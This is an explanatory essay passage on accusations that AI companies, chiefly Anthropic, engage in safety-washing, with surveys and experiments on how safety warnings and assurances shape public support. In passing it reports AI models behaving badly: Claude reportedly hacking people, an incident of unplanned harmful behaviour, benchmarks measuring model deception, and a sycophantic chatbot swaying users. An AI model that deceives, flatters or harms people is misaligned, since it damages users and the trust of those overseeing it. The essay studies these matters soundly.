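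Finally, reassurance may weaken the pressure for a moratorium. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of frontier AI. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she responds to people who ask why she attacks Anthropic when there are worse companies. She argues that every AI company does harm by trying to build superintelligence, but that Anthropic does further harm by popularising the "premature idea that superintelligence can be built safely". Nobody yet knows whether that idea is true. If the public comes to believe it, the debate shifts from whether to build superintelligence to which company should build it.

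The difficulty with this last argument is that companies also issue warnings, which may have the opposite effect to their assurances. In its share prospectus, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chevron's butterfly advertisements carried no comparable warning about oil. If Anthropic is safety-washing, it would have to be giving a false impression of how well it can control the danger, since it discloses the danger itself. People who hear both messages could become more frightened or more trusting.

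### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

One of these worries can be tested with numbers. AI companies often support their safety claims with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that anyone can use to compare models. If cleverer models automatically score higher on a "safety" benchmark, a company can report progress on safety when it has only built a cleverer model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Safetywashing*, measured how often benchmarks had this flaw.

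They began with the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so the researchers used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. This combination accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are reversed, with the most capable model ranked least safe.

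Scores on several well-known safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests whether it can predict ordinary moral judgements. Both tests reward knowledge, so broader training helps a model reject the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains and predict what most people would call unfair.

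Other benchmarks were negatively correlated with capability. MACHIAVELLI, which puts a model in text adventures and records how often it deceives or harms other characters, had a correlation of roughly −0.5. WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons, came close to −0.9 when a lower score counted as safer, so on that measure models were becoming more dangerous as they improved. The result could also depend on how researchers scored a test. Some measures of whether a model knows how likely it is to be right rose with capability because they rewarded both correct answers and well-judged confidence. A measure of well-judged confidence alone was nearly independent of capability.

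A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, and its users are better off. But the correlation matters when deciding who deserves credit for the improvement and where money for safety should go. If ordinary commercial development will raise the score anyway, a safety team that raises it has added little. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers report how closely their benchmarks track capability and concentrate on properties that scaling alone does not improve. This is good advice, but a property can be independent of capability and also unimportant, so a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures an important property.

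The models in the study are now several generations old, and its figures describe the benchmarks of 2024. The concern is still relevant, and Fearnley and Habli raised it again in 2025. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and the senior researcher on the 2024 paper, has since accused a company of safety-washing, the same charge the paper made about benchmarks.

### Working on safety inside an AI company

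Some critics go further and say that the world would be safer if nobody did safety research inside AI companies.

They argue in part that safety work improves the product. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training a model on people's ratings of its replies. That method turned hard-to-control text predictors into chatbots that ordinary people wanted to use, and the chatbots brought in the money for larger models. A filter that stops a model from insulting customers also makes the model easier to sell to a bank.

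Critics also object to Anthropic's founding. Seven former OpenAI employees started the company in 2021, and Nolan reports that they did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Critics reply that adding another company at the frontier sped up the race, which left less time for everyone's safety research, and that nothing Anthropic has discovered makes up for the lost time. Judging this argument would require knowing how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without a third serious rival.

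People who stay at the companies answer that if they left, development would continue with fewer safeguards, and they can point to specific protections. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a public reply that Amodei wrote in October 2026 to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised Anthropic. Amodei said that tests of whether Anthropic's models could help people make biological weapons had given concerning results, and that the company had detected and blocked possible attempts to use them for this. If the staff who built those safeguards had resigned in protest, the models might well have gone on sale anyway.

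Safety researchers have other reasons to stay at a company. They can see what it is doing, and only insiders can blow the whistle. Colleagues who build more capable models may take the danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who worries about it. A company's internal politics can also change, and it helps to have the right people in place when that happens. But these benefits depend on what people do with their position, so the ability to blow the whistle is not a reason to stay for someone who would never do it.

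How easily the company could replace a researcher also matters. If it could hire someone equally good within a month, her resignation would remove almost no protection, but her staying adds almost none either. If she is nearly irreplaceable, both her work and her threat to leave are valuable.

Whether safety staff as a whole do net harm depends on how much their work reduces risk and how much, if at all, their reassuring presence lowers the chance of a binding law. Suppose, as a made-up example, that their work cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 12% to 10%, and that a binding law would cut it to 2% with or without them. Suppose the law has a 10% chance of passing while they are there. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2%, or 9.2%. Without them, the risk would be the same if the law's chance of passing rose to 28%, since 0.72 × 12% + 0.28 × 2% is also 9.2%. In this example, safety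 staff therefore do net harm only if their presence lowers the law's chance of passing by more than 18 percentage points, which is a large political effect for a safety team to have. But if their technical work cut the risk only from 10.2% to 10%, lowering the law's chance by about two points would be enough to cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured either quantity, which is one reason well-informed people still disagree.

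People who fear AI catastrophe can disagree about whether to work at the companies developing AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, but he stayed at the company. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found replies like this more shocking than the resignation. If Hubinger and Coxon agree about the risk, they must disagree mostly about what would happen if people like them left.

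Coxon's departure gives some evidence on that. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that attention to AI risk surged in the days after his post, helped by company chief executives who called for a slowdown. Hendrycks campaigns on the subject and has an interest in saying so. Still, one engineer who resigns publicly can evidently reach people whom years of careful internal work would not. The effect would probably shrink with each further resignation as reporters lose interest.

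Anthropic responded to Coxon that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both statements may be true, but the first only compares Anthropic with its rivals. Coxon had accused everyone in the race of gambling with people's lives, and having better safeguards than the others does little to answer that accusation.

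Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, rejects that comparison altogether. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, he asks what difference it makes whether an AI built by OpenAI or one built by Anthropic kills everyone, particularly if Anthropic's does it a little earlier. He grants that a more powerful model is hugely profitable for whoever has it. To the claim that advanced AI is coming whether people like it or not, he replies "Nope", because he thinks the companies can continue only while most people don't know what the forum's readers know. His question is a good one if both companies are about equally likely to lose control. But if Anthropic's care cut the chance by even a tenth, it would matter a great deal which company built it first.

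### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* brought many of these complaints together on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The three-sentence statement objects that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, although the company itself warns that such AI could escape human control and concentrate great power in few hands. It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good.

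The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the Statement. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says that it "joined" a coalition, but its newsletter says that it led the Statement, and the contact addresses on the Statement's website are the center's. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the center's three charges against Anthropic, which are that it warns of recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

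*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signatories by the evening of 19 November. By 24 November there were more than 1,000. The signatories were unusually varied. They included Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute published the 2023 pause letter, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Elmore, Samin and the founder of PauseAI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible under the name Beff Jezos, also signed, as did Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models. So did Thomas Metzinger, who had accused the European Commission's expert group of ethics washing seven years earlier, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the movements from which much of AI safety grew. Others included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three winners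 of the Fields Medal in mathematics, several novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal.

Such a list shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but few of the signatories have inspected the company's safeguards, and winning a Fields Medal does not qualify someone to do so. A few signatories also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company.

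According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic went ahead with its share sale, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That day, more than a hundred protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. The company's value closed at about $1.76 trillion, so the Statement did not deter investors on the first day. By 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, but no evidence links that fall to the signatories.

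The company's spokesperson later told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to create a race to the top and show that "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". This restates the strategy the signatories object to but does not address their specific charges.

Amodei had given a fuller defence three weeks before the Statement, in his reply to Calvin. He listed choices that he said had lost Anthropic money or political favour, including the biological safeguards, support for a Californian AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, a delay to one of its most powerful models, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that some actions on Calvin's list had been mistakes, and Mowshowitz's summary suggests that these included a letter telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked people were best understood as a misconfiguration. He also wrote that something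 would be wrong if nobody harshly criticised a company of Anthropic's size.

Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real, though he thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to make several of them. He concludes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". In his list, Amodei compares Anthropic with what a less scrupulous company would have done, while most of the critics who fear catastrophe compare it with what they think would be safe.

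The Statement calls for no law, treaty or pause, and its signatories could not have agreed on one. PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want international agreements to hold back more powerful systems, and Verdon's movement wants the opposite. Advocates of open models want to put powerful AI in more hands, which alarms those who fear that someone will use it to make a weapon. To the Center for AI Safety, "self-serving regulation" means rules too weak to restrain Anthropic, but an accelerationist can read it as rules strict enough to keep out Anthropic's smaller competitors. Hendrycks said the people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", and a legislator who wanted to act on their Statement would have to choose between them.

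## The charge that safety warnings are self-serving, and the defence

Critics who accuse AI companies of safety-washing think the companies play down the danger, while other critics think the companies exaggerate it. This second group thinks executives who talk about human extinction are advertising their products, changing the subject or asking for laws that would hurt their competitors.

Many of the critics wrote in September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger agreed with him about the danger. Matthew Petti, writing in Reason that month, found it strange that the most dramatic warnings about AI came from inside the companies building it.

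### Warnings as advertising

According to the hype charge, warning that AI could end civilisation helps sell it, because a machine that dangerous must be very capable, and people will pay a lot for that capability. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that such a machine can surely handle some work emails. He thinks AI companies need a pitch this grand because they spend enormous sums on a business model that is still speculative. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

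Serazio's own research suggests that companies have other ways to sell AI to consumers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found ordinary selling points among their themes, including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Warnings seem more likely to impress investors, who are paying for what future models might do. But a company can also impress investors by showing them what its models do now, which is less likely to frighten legislators.

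Seymour goes further and argues that the danger is a fantasy. Researchers may say that a language model has a goal because this helps them predict its behaviour, but in his view it has no more inner purpose than a thermostat. He thinks the extinction story mistakes this convenient description for a real cause, which then produces further goals such as self-preservation. However, safety depends on how a system behaves, and a chess program takes its opponent's queen without any desire to win. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was far from extinction, but it showed that unplanned and harmful behaviour is real.

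### Changing the subject

Some critics say talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports the linguist Emily Bender's comment to the BBC that companies are saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) blames the press as well. He thinks its obsession with doomsday hides the deadlier problem that American regulators no longer function.

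This charge assumes that people have a fixed amount of attention, so that worrying about one harm means neglecting another. Some evidence suggests otherwise. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares its own survey of 4,260 AI researchers with an official 2023 survey of the British public. Asked to choose from a list of possible harms, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The official survey ran from July to October, a few months after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, so the public still had present harms in mind after that wave of warnings. But the warnings of 2026 have been much louder, and legislators may be easier to distract than the public because they have to choose which bills to work on.

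### Shutting out rivals

The exclusion charge is that fear of AI is used to justify rules that only large companies can meet. Petti writes that would-be regulators, including industry leaders, are pushing to leave AI with an "unaccountable monopoly". He argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public less informed about AI and without the technology to defend itself against harmful uses.

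A safety rule can help a large company by placing a heavier burden on its smaller competitors. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on audits. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would have to spend twice its revenue. The large company could support the law for honest reasons and still gain from it. Developers of open models have a further difficulty, because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. A law requiring developers to be able to withdraw their models would amount to a ban on releasing open models.

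The charge predates the present alarm. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by fast.ai, warned that strict rules would leave the most powerful AI to groups rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it, and that these groups could become stronger than any state. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) describes a "permissioned frontier", where the best scientists can do advanced work only by joining a few secretive laboratories. It attributes this to many separate decisions, most of them well-intentioned, rather than to a plot.

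Legislators can deal with the cost to start-ups by exempting small developers, as Amodei's November proposals would. That exemption would not help an open model that reaches the frontier, and the critics are right that there is a real conflict here. Letting anyone download the most capable models is reckless if they are as dangerous as Amodei believes. If he is wrong, restricting them gives a few companies power for no good reason.

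The critics also fear different kinds of government. Petti fears one strong enough to enforce a monopoly, while Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, fears one that lets the people building AI decide how it governs them. Both concerns could apply to a law that the companies wrote themselves, which scholars call regulatory capture.

### Are researchers outside the companies as worried?

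Alexander replied to all three charges in October 2026 and called them "clearly false". He first argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those who work there. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, whom he describes as mostly academics. By his account, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

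AI Impacts' summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, confirms the survey's size and date but gives no figures for extinction. Figures from the previous year's survey make "over half" look high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 2023 survey asked 1,321 researchers the question in the wording Alexander quotes, and that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. A median of 5% means that at least half answered 5% or less, so no more than half can have answered 10% or more.

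The wording of the question also affected the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the version they saw. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% on most versions and 10% on one. Alexander's figure is therefore believable if researchers became somewhat more worried in 2024, or if he took it from the version that drew the highest answers. It would be safer to say that roughly four or five in ten researchers saw a chance of at least 10%, which is still a large number of people for a corporate plot to involve.

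O'Donovan and colleagues seem to have found something quite different when they asked researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, which some people would count as the same fear. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. And 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

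The two surveys are compatible because their questions were different. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of extinction some day and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. She can also think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, as 68% of the researchers in the 2023 survey did.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for probabilities at all, because it treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. They are right that designing neural networks doesn't make anyone an expert on human extinction. The objection matters to anyone who uses the 2024 survey as evidence that AI is dangerous, but less to Alexander, who only needs to show that people outside the companies are worried.

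But he also needs a comparison with people inside them, which his figures do not provide. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey does, and it supports his case. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and in industry. Researchers in companies were also more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which is the opposite of what a campaign to spread fear would produce. Many of these companies are far from the frontier of AI development, so the result is weak evidence of what staff at Anthropic or OpenAI think.

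Alexander thinks researchers would be more worried now than in 2024. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This fits Alexander's guess, though the survey question was about policy rather than extinction.

Alexander also names people who gave up money or position to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Alexander says Hinton had no tie to a major AI company, but this was true only after he resigned. Yann LeCun, who shared the award, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't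 worried. If warnings were simply good for business, LeCun would have a reason to give them too.

Petti partly answers this by arguing that many frontier researchers and their fiercest critics share an "almost religious belief" that superintelligence will soon replace humanity. If so, they may be independent of the companies' money but not of one another, and their agreement is weaker evidence because they learned the idea from the same sources. This is a reason to examine their arguments, but by calling it a belief Petti also concedes that they mean what they say.

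### Fears older than the companies

Alexander's second argument is that AI executives had the same fears before they had anything to sell. Amodei joined a discussion about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate.

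That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that might eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win, so Brockman apparently did not see talk of catastrophe as a way to promote the company.

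This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to promote Anthropic. But the same fears helped create the companies. Seymour points out that these fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. A founder can sincerely believe AI is dangerous and also find that this belief attracts staff and money.

### Would the plots make sense?

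Alexander also argues, with good reason, that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that wanted to distract people from plagiarism and water use could surely find a subject less likely to make them want it shut down. A company that wanted favourable laws would be taking a large risk by telling legislators that its product might kill everyone, because they might believe it and ban the product.

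However, companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and warnings that hurt the industry could still help one company in it. A reputation for caution is worth more to Anthropic than to a rival that has never claimed to be cautious. The warnings have not been ruinous so far, since Anthropic's share sale succeeded with such a warning in the prospectus. Investors may have bought the shares despite the warning, or without reading it.

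### What sincerity does not settle

Alexander answers the people who allege a conspiracy, but several critics do not allege one. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Serazio says that warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, writes that the people giving the warnings believe them, and calls the resulting marketing hype a "byproduct". A discussion from 2013 does not answer these critics, because they object to the effect of the warnings.

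The science writer Philip Ball makes a version of this complaint in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect magazine. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks these men now seem to believe the myth themselves. Their warnings add to it by implying that AI is dangerous precisely because such geniuses made it. When people also think of technical progress as a law of nature, Ball says, "the narrative capture is complete".

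Ball's example is Hinton's appearance on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026. Hinton said Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", and the presenter could respond only with shock. Ball would have liked her to question Hinton's framing of the subject as well as the number.

Ball is right that building a model does not qualify someone to predict how governments, armies and markets will respond to it. But its builders are well placed to say whether it deceives its testers, and the public would lose useful information by ignoring them because they work in the industry. However, people who trust engineers on technical questions may also trust them on what they should be allowed to do.

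### "This is dangerous, so trust the careful builder"

A company can combine a warning about AI with a reassurance to justify building it. As Seymour puts it, "The risk is the justification." The reasoning is that if conscientious people do not build AI, worse people will. The company uses the warning to establish that it matters who builds AI, then offers the reassurance as the reason it should be the one to do so.

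Suppose a careful company always runs half the risk of catastrophe that a careless one would. If the careless company would run a 2% risk, the careful one removes one percentage point, and if it would run a 20% risk, the careful one removes ten. A more frightening warning therefore makes the careful company look more valuable. But the careful company's own risk is also higher in the second case, at 10% instead of 1%, so the same warning strengthens the case for letting nobody build AI. Listeners who think AI is inevitable will count the warning in favour of the careful company, while those who think society can still refuse AI will count it against both companies.

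O'Donovan and colleagues found a pattern that fits this. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think so. Those who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Since so few of them named that worry, the researchers who held it and those who wanted speed may be mostly different people, but a belief in inevitability is evidently associated with both attitudes.

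The combined message can still be honest. A surgeon may truthfully say that an operation is dangerous and that the patient should choose someone experienced, even if she is the most experienced surgeon in town. The patient can check her record, ask another doctor and decide against the operation. A candid AI company would use much the same words as a manipulative one, so a company's conduct is better evidence of its honesty than its language is.

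A candid company would tell investors what it tells legislators. Anthropic's prospectus did contain the warning about existential risk. This counts in the company's favour, but less than it would if companies had no legal duty to tell investors about serious risks. A candid company would also publish test results that outsiders can check, and continue to warn when a warning helps a competitor. Warnings that were strongest when a rival was ahead, or when a bill threatened open models, would suggest self-interest.

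The company would also leave the decision to somebody else. Amodei has asked for regulators who could block the training of his own models, which is hard to explain as salesmanship. But he weakens the message when he says that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because he is telling frightened listeners that the option many of them would prefer is not available. He may well believe this, but they should be able to judge it separately from his warning.

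Researchers could test whether a company's warning and its assurances strengthen each other by dividing people into four groups, which would read the warning, the assurances, both, or neither. The messages strengthen each other if reading both raises support for the company's work by more than the sum of their separate effects. That result would not prove manipulation, because a true warning and an honest assurance could have the same effect.

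## Whether safety assurances change what the public accepts

Nobody appears to have run that four-group experiment on a frontier AI company, but researchers have tested parts of it. The closest test is a short experiment in a survey about machine consciousness.

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked people to imagine working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning it could perceive the world and feel things such as pleasure and pain. One group learned nothing more, another read that the company had no safeguards to make painful experiences less likely for the AI, and a third read that it had such safeguards. Everyone then rated their support for the project. The table shows the share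 who supported it somewhat or strongly, among the 1,293 people who took part in the experiment.

| | Nothing said | No safeguards | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 42% | 21% | 48% |
| AI researchers | 54% | 22% | 56% |

Reading that safeguards were missing halved the public's support, while reading that they existed had much less effect. When Dreksler and colleagues combined the two samples, support in the safeguards group did not differ significantly from support in the group that had read nothing about safeguards. Reading that safeguards existed may still have a small effect on the public. With about 250 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 15.

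People may assume that a company has safeguards until they hear otherwise. If so, an assurance adds little support by itself but could restore support lost after a warning. Assurances would then be especially useful to an industry whose leaders keep issuing warnings.

The experiment is only a rough guide to how safety assurances affect acceptance, because its safeguards protected the AI from suffering and did nothing to protect people from the AI. Many respondents also objected to this kind of project in principle. Elsewhere in the survey, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build an AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. An assurance about a medical chatbot might affect acceptance quite differently.

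### Promises, standards and labels

Two Belgian experiments suggest that assurances may not repair the damage done by warnings. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest asked people about government plans to use AI to find potholes, detect tax fraud and follow crowds at events through their mobile phones. Everyone read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and data security, and that it was not always clear why an AI program reached a decision. Some also read assurances. Those in the first experiment covered supervision by independent lawyers, explainable decisions and limits on the data the government would use. Those in the second covered human review, checks for discrimination and secure storage.

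Hardly any of this changed people's trust or support for the plans. The assurances about discrimination and secure storage seemed to help slightly, but the result was not robust. People's existing attitudes, such as how much they worried about privacy, predicted their answers far better. One respondent called privacy "the magic word government uses when it suits them". Kleizen and colleagues concluded that guidelines for trustworthy AI may help prevent scandals in the long term, but that governments should not expect them to win people over quickly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, likewise reports that general information about AI ethics had little effect in Belgium.

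In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore to rate how much they trusted imaginary AI companies. Each description gave five facts about a company: how much it explained about its technology, whether it considered the benefits to society and listened to customers, whose standards it followed, what data it used, and how well its technology coped with complex situations. Every participant rated 40 descriptions, and the researchers analysed the last 27.

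A company with the worst entry on all five counts scored about 2.9. Explaining its technology fully added 1.8 points, and thinking about society and taking customers' feedback added 1.5. Following international standards instead of its own code added 0.6. Technology that could handle a wide variety of complex situations added only 0.1.

These results support the critics, because trust depended much more on how open and considerate a company seemed than on how well its product worked. Prissé and colleagues note that nothing in the descriptions suggested that participants would understand the explanations, so merely offering them may have been enough to raise trust. Trusting such a company could still be reasonable, since experts could check explanations that ordinary customers cannot follow. The method probably exaggerates the effects, because someone reading 40 nearly identical descriptions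 has little to go on except the few lines that change.

The evidence on certificates is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of software that manages people's investments, reviews several earlier experiments, some of which found that labels had no effect on trust. One found that a label raised trust in a system below a tipping point but added nothing above it. If that pattern held for AI generally, labels would mainly raise trust in the products that least deserved them. In one survey, though, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called certificates very important in choosing a financial adviser.

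Who gives the assurance also seems to matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of AI companies, cites research from several industries showing that people find audited claims more credible than self-reported ones. They have good reason to if the auditor is independent and competent, but a poor audit might reassure them just as much.

Warnings on a product can have little influence on what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter and agree with its users. Labels warning of this slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. A label that only identified the chatbot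 as AI made no detectable difference. Disclaimers might even backfire by making a product look candid. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that they create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions, though one of its measures asked people how much a disclaimer had influenced them, which they may not know.

### Optimistic and alarming messages

Other experiments test general optimism or alarm about AI. They are relevant because companies usually promise benefits and safety together, but none isolates the effect of a guardrail.

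*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from March 2020 that divided 1,936 American adults into four groups. One group read a "social progress" message that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" message that it could disrupt lives and end humanity. The third group read both messages and the fourth read neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 after the hopeful message, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. The difference between the hopeful and frightening messages was small, at 0.17 standard deviations, and neither of those two groups differed significantly from the people who had read no message.

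Pictures made the messages more effective. Support ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful message with images of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri to 2.22 among those who saw the frightening message with images of killer robots from films. Bingaman and colleagues point out that reading one sentence once is weak exposure, and that people ordinarily hear such messages repeatedly.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans that used longer texts about AI's effect on the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, positive texts raised people's opinion of that effect by 20.5 points, and negative texts lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. It averaged 42 among people who had read nothing, and the negative texts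 raised it by 5.4 points.

The positive texts lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points. This fall is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (one-sided p = 0.069), although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding. Only the version attributed to a news outlet had a significant effect, lowering support by 6 points, and average support still remained well above the middle of the scale. In both directions, opinions about regulation shifted about a fifth as much as beliefs about the environment.

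*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested messages much closer to political talk of guardrails. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, using fictitious political statements about AI, automation and jobs. An optimistic statement promised growth and policies to promote the technology. A pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers. A balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers.

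Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. The balanced statement, which promised both to promote AI and to protect people from it, raised the share by 4 points.

It also seems to have made them less likely to campaign for any. Battiston and colleagues offered all participants a choice of real Change.org petitions, and reading a statement that was not pessimistic lowered people's willingness to sign one by about 3 points. This is some of the best evidence for the critics, because legislators hear more from people who campaign for a law than from people who tell a pollster they want it. But the effect is small, and a promise to protect jobs may affect people differently from a promise to prevent a catastrophe.

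The alarming messages in the last two experiments had larger effects than the comforting ones. Dreksler and colleagues also found that missing safeguards mattered more than existing ones. An industry that issues both warnings and assurances may therefore lose more support than it gains.

Even if assurances make people trust AI companies, that trust can keep development going only if it affects what people want from the law. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found in a 2023 survey that Americans who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing development or banning advanced AI. This is a correlation, and some people may trust companies because they dislike regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025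 and found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulating AI. Both findings could be right, since someone can trust a company and accept rules for it but still oppose a ban.

### How people react to what seems certain

Safety assurances often come with the claim that somebody will build advanced AI anyway. Psychologists have found that people tend to rationalise outcomes that seem certain and resist those that still seem avoidable.

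Just before the 2000 US presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave 288 people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. They reported in 2002 that the more likely a candidate's victory seemed, the more desirable both his supporters and his opponents found it. People with no party preference did not show this effect, which suggests that partisans were coming to accept an outcome they cared about.

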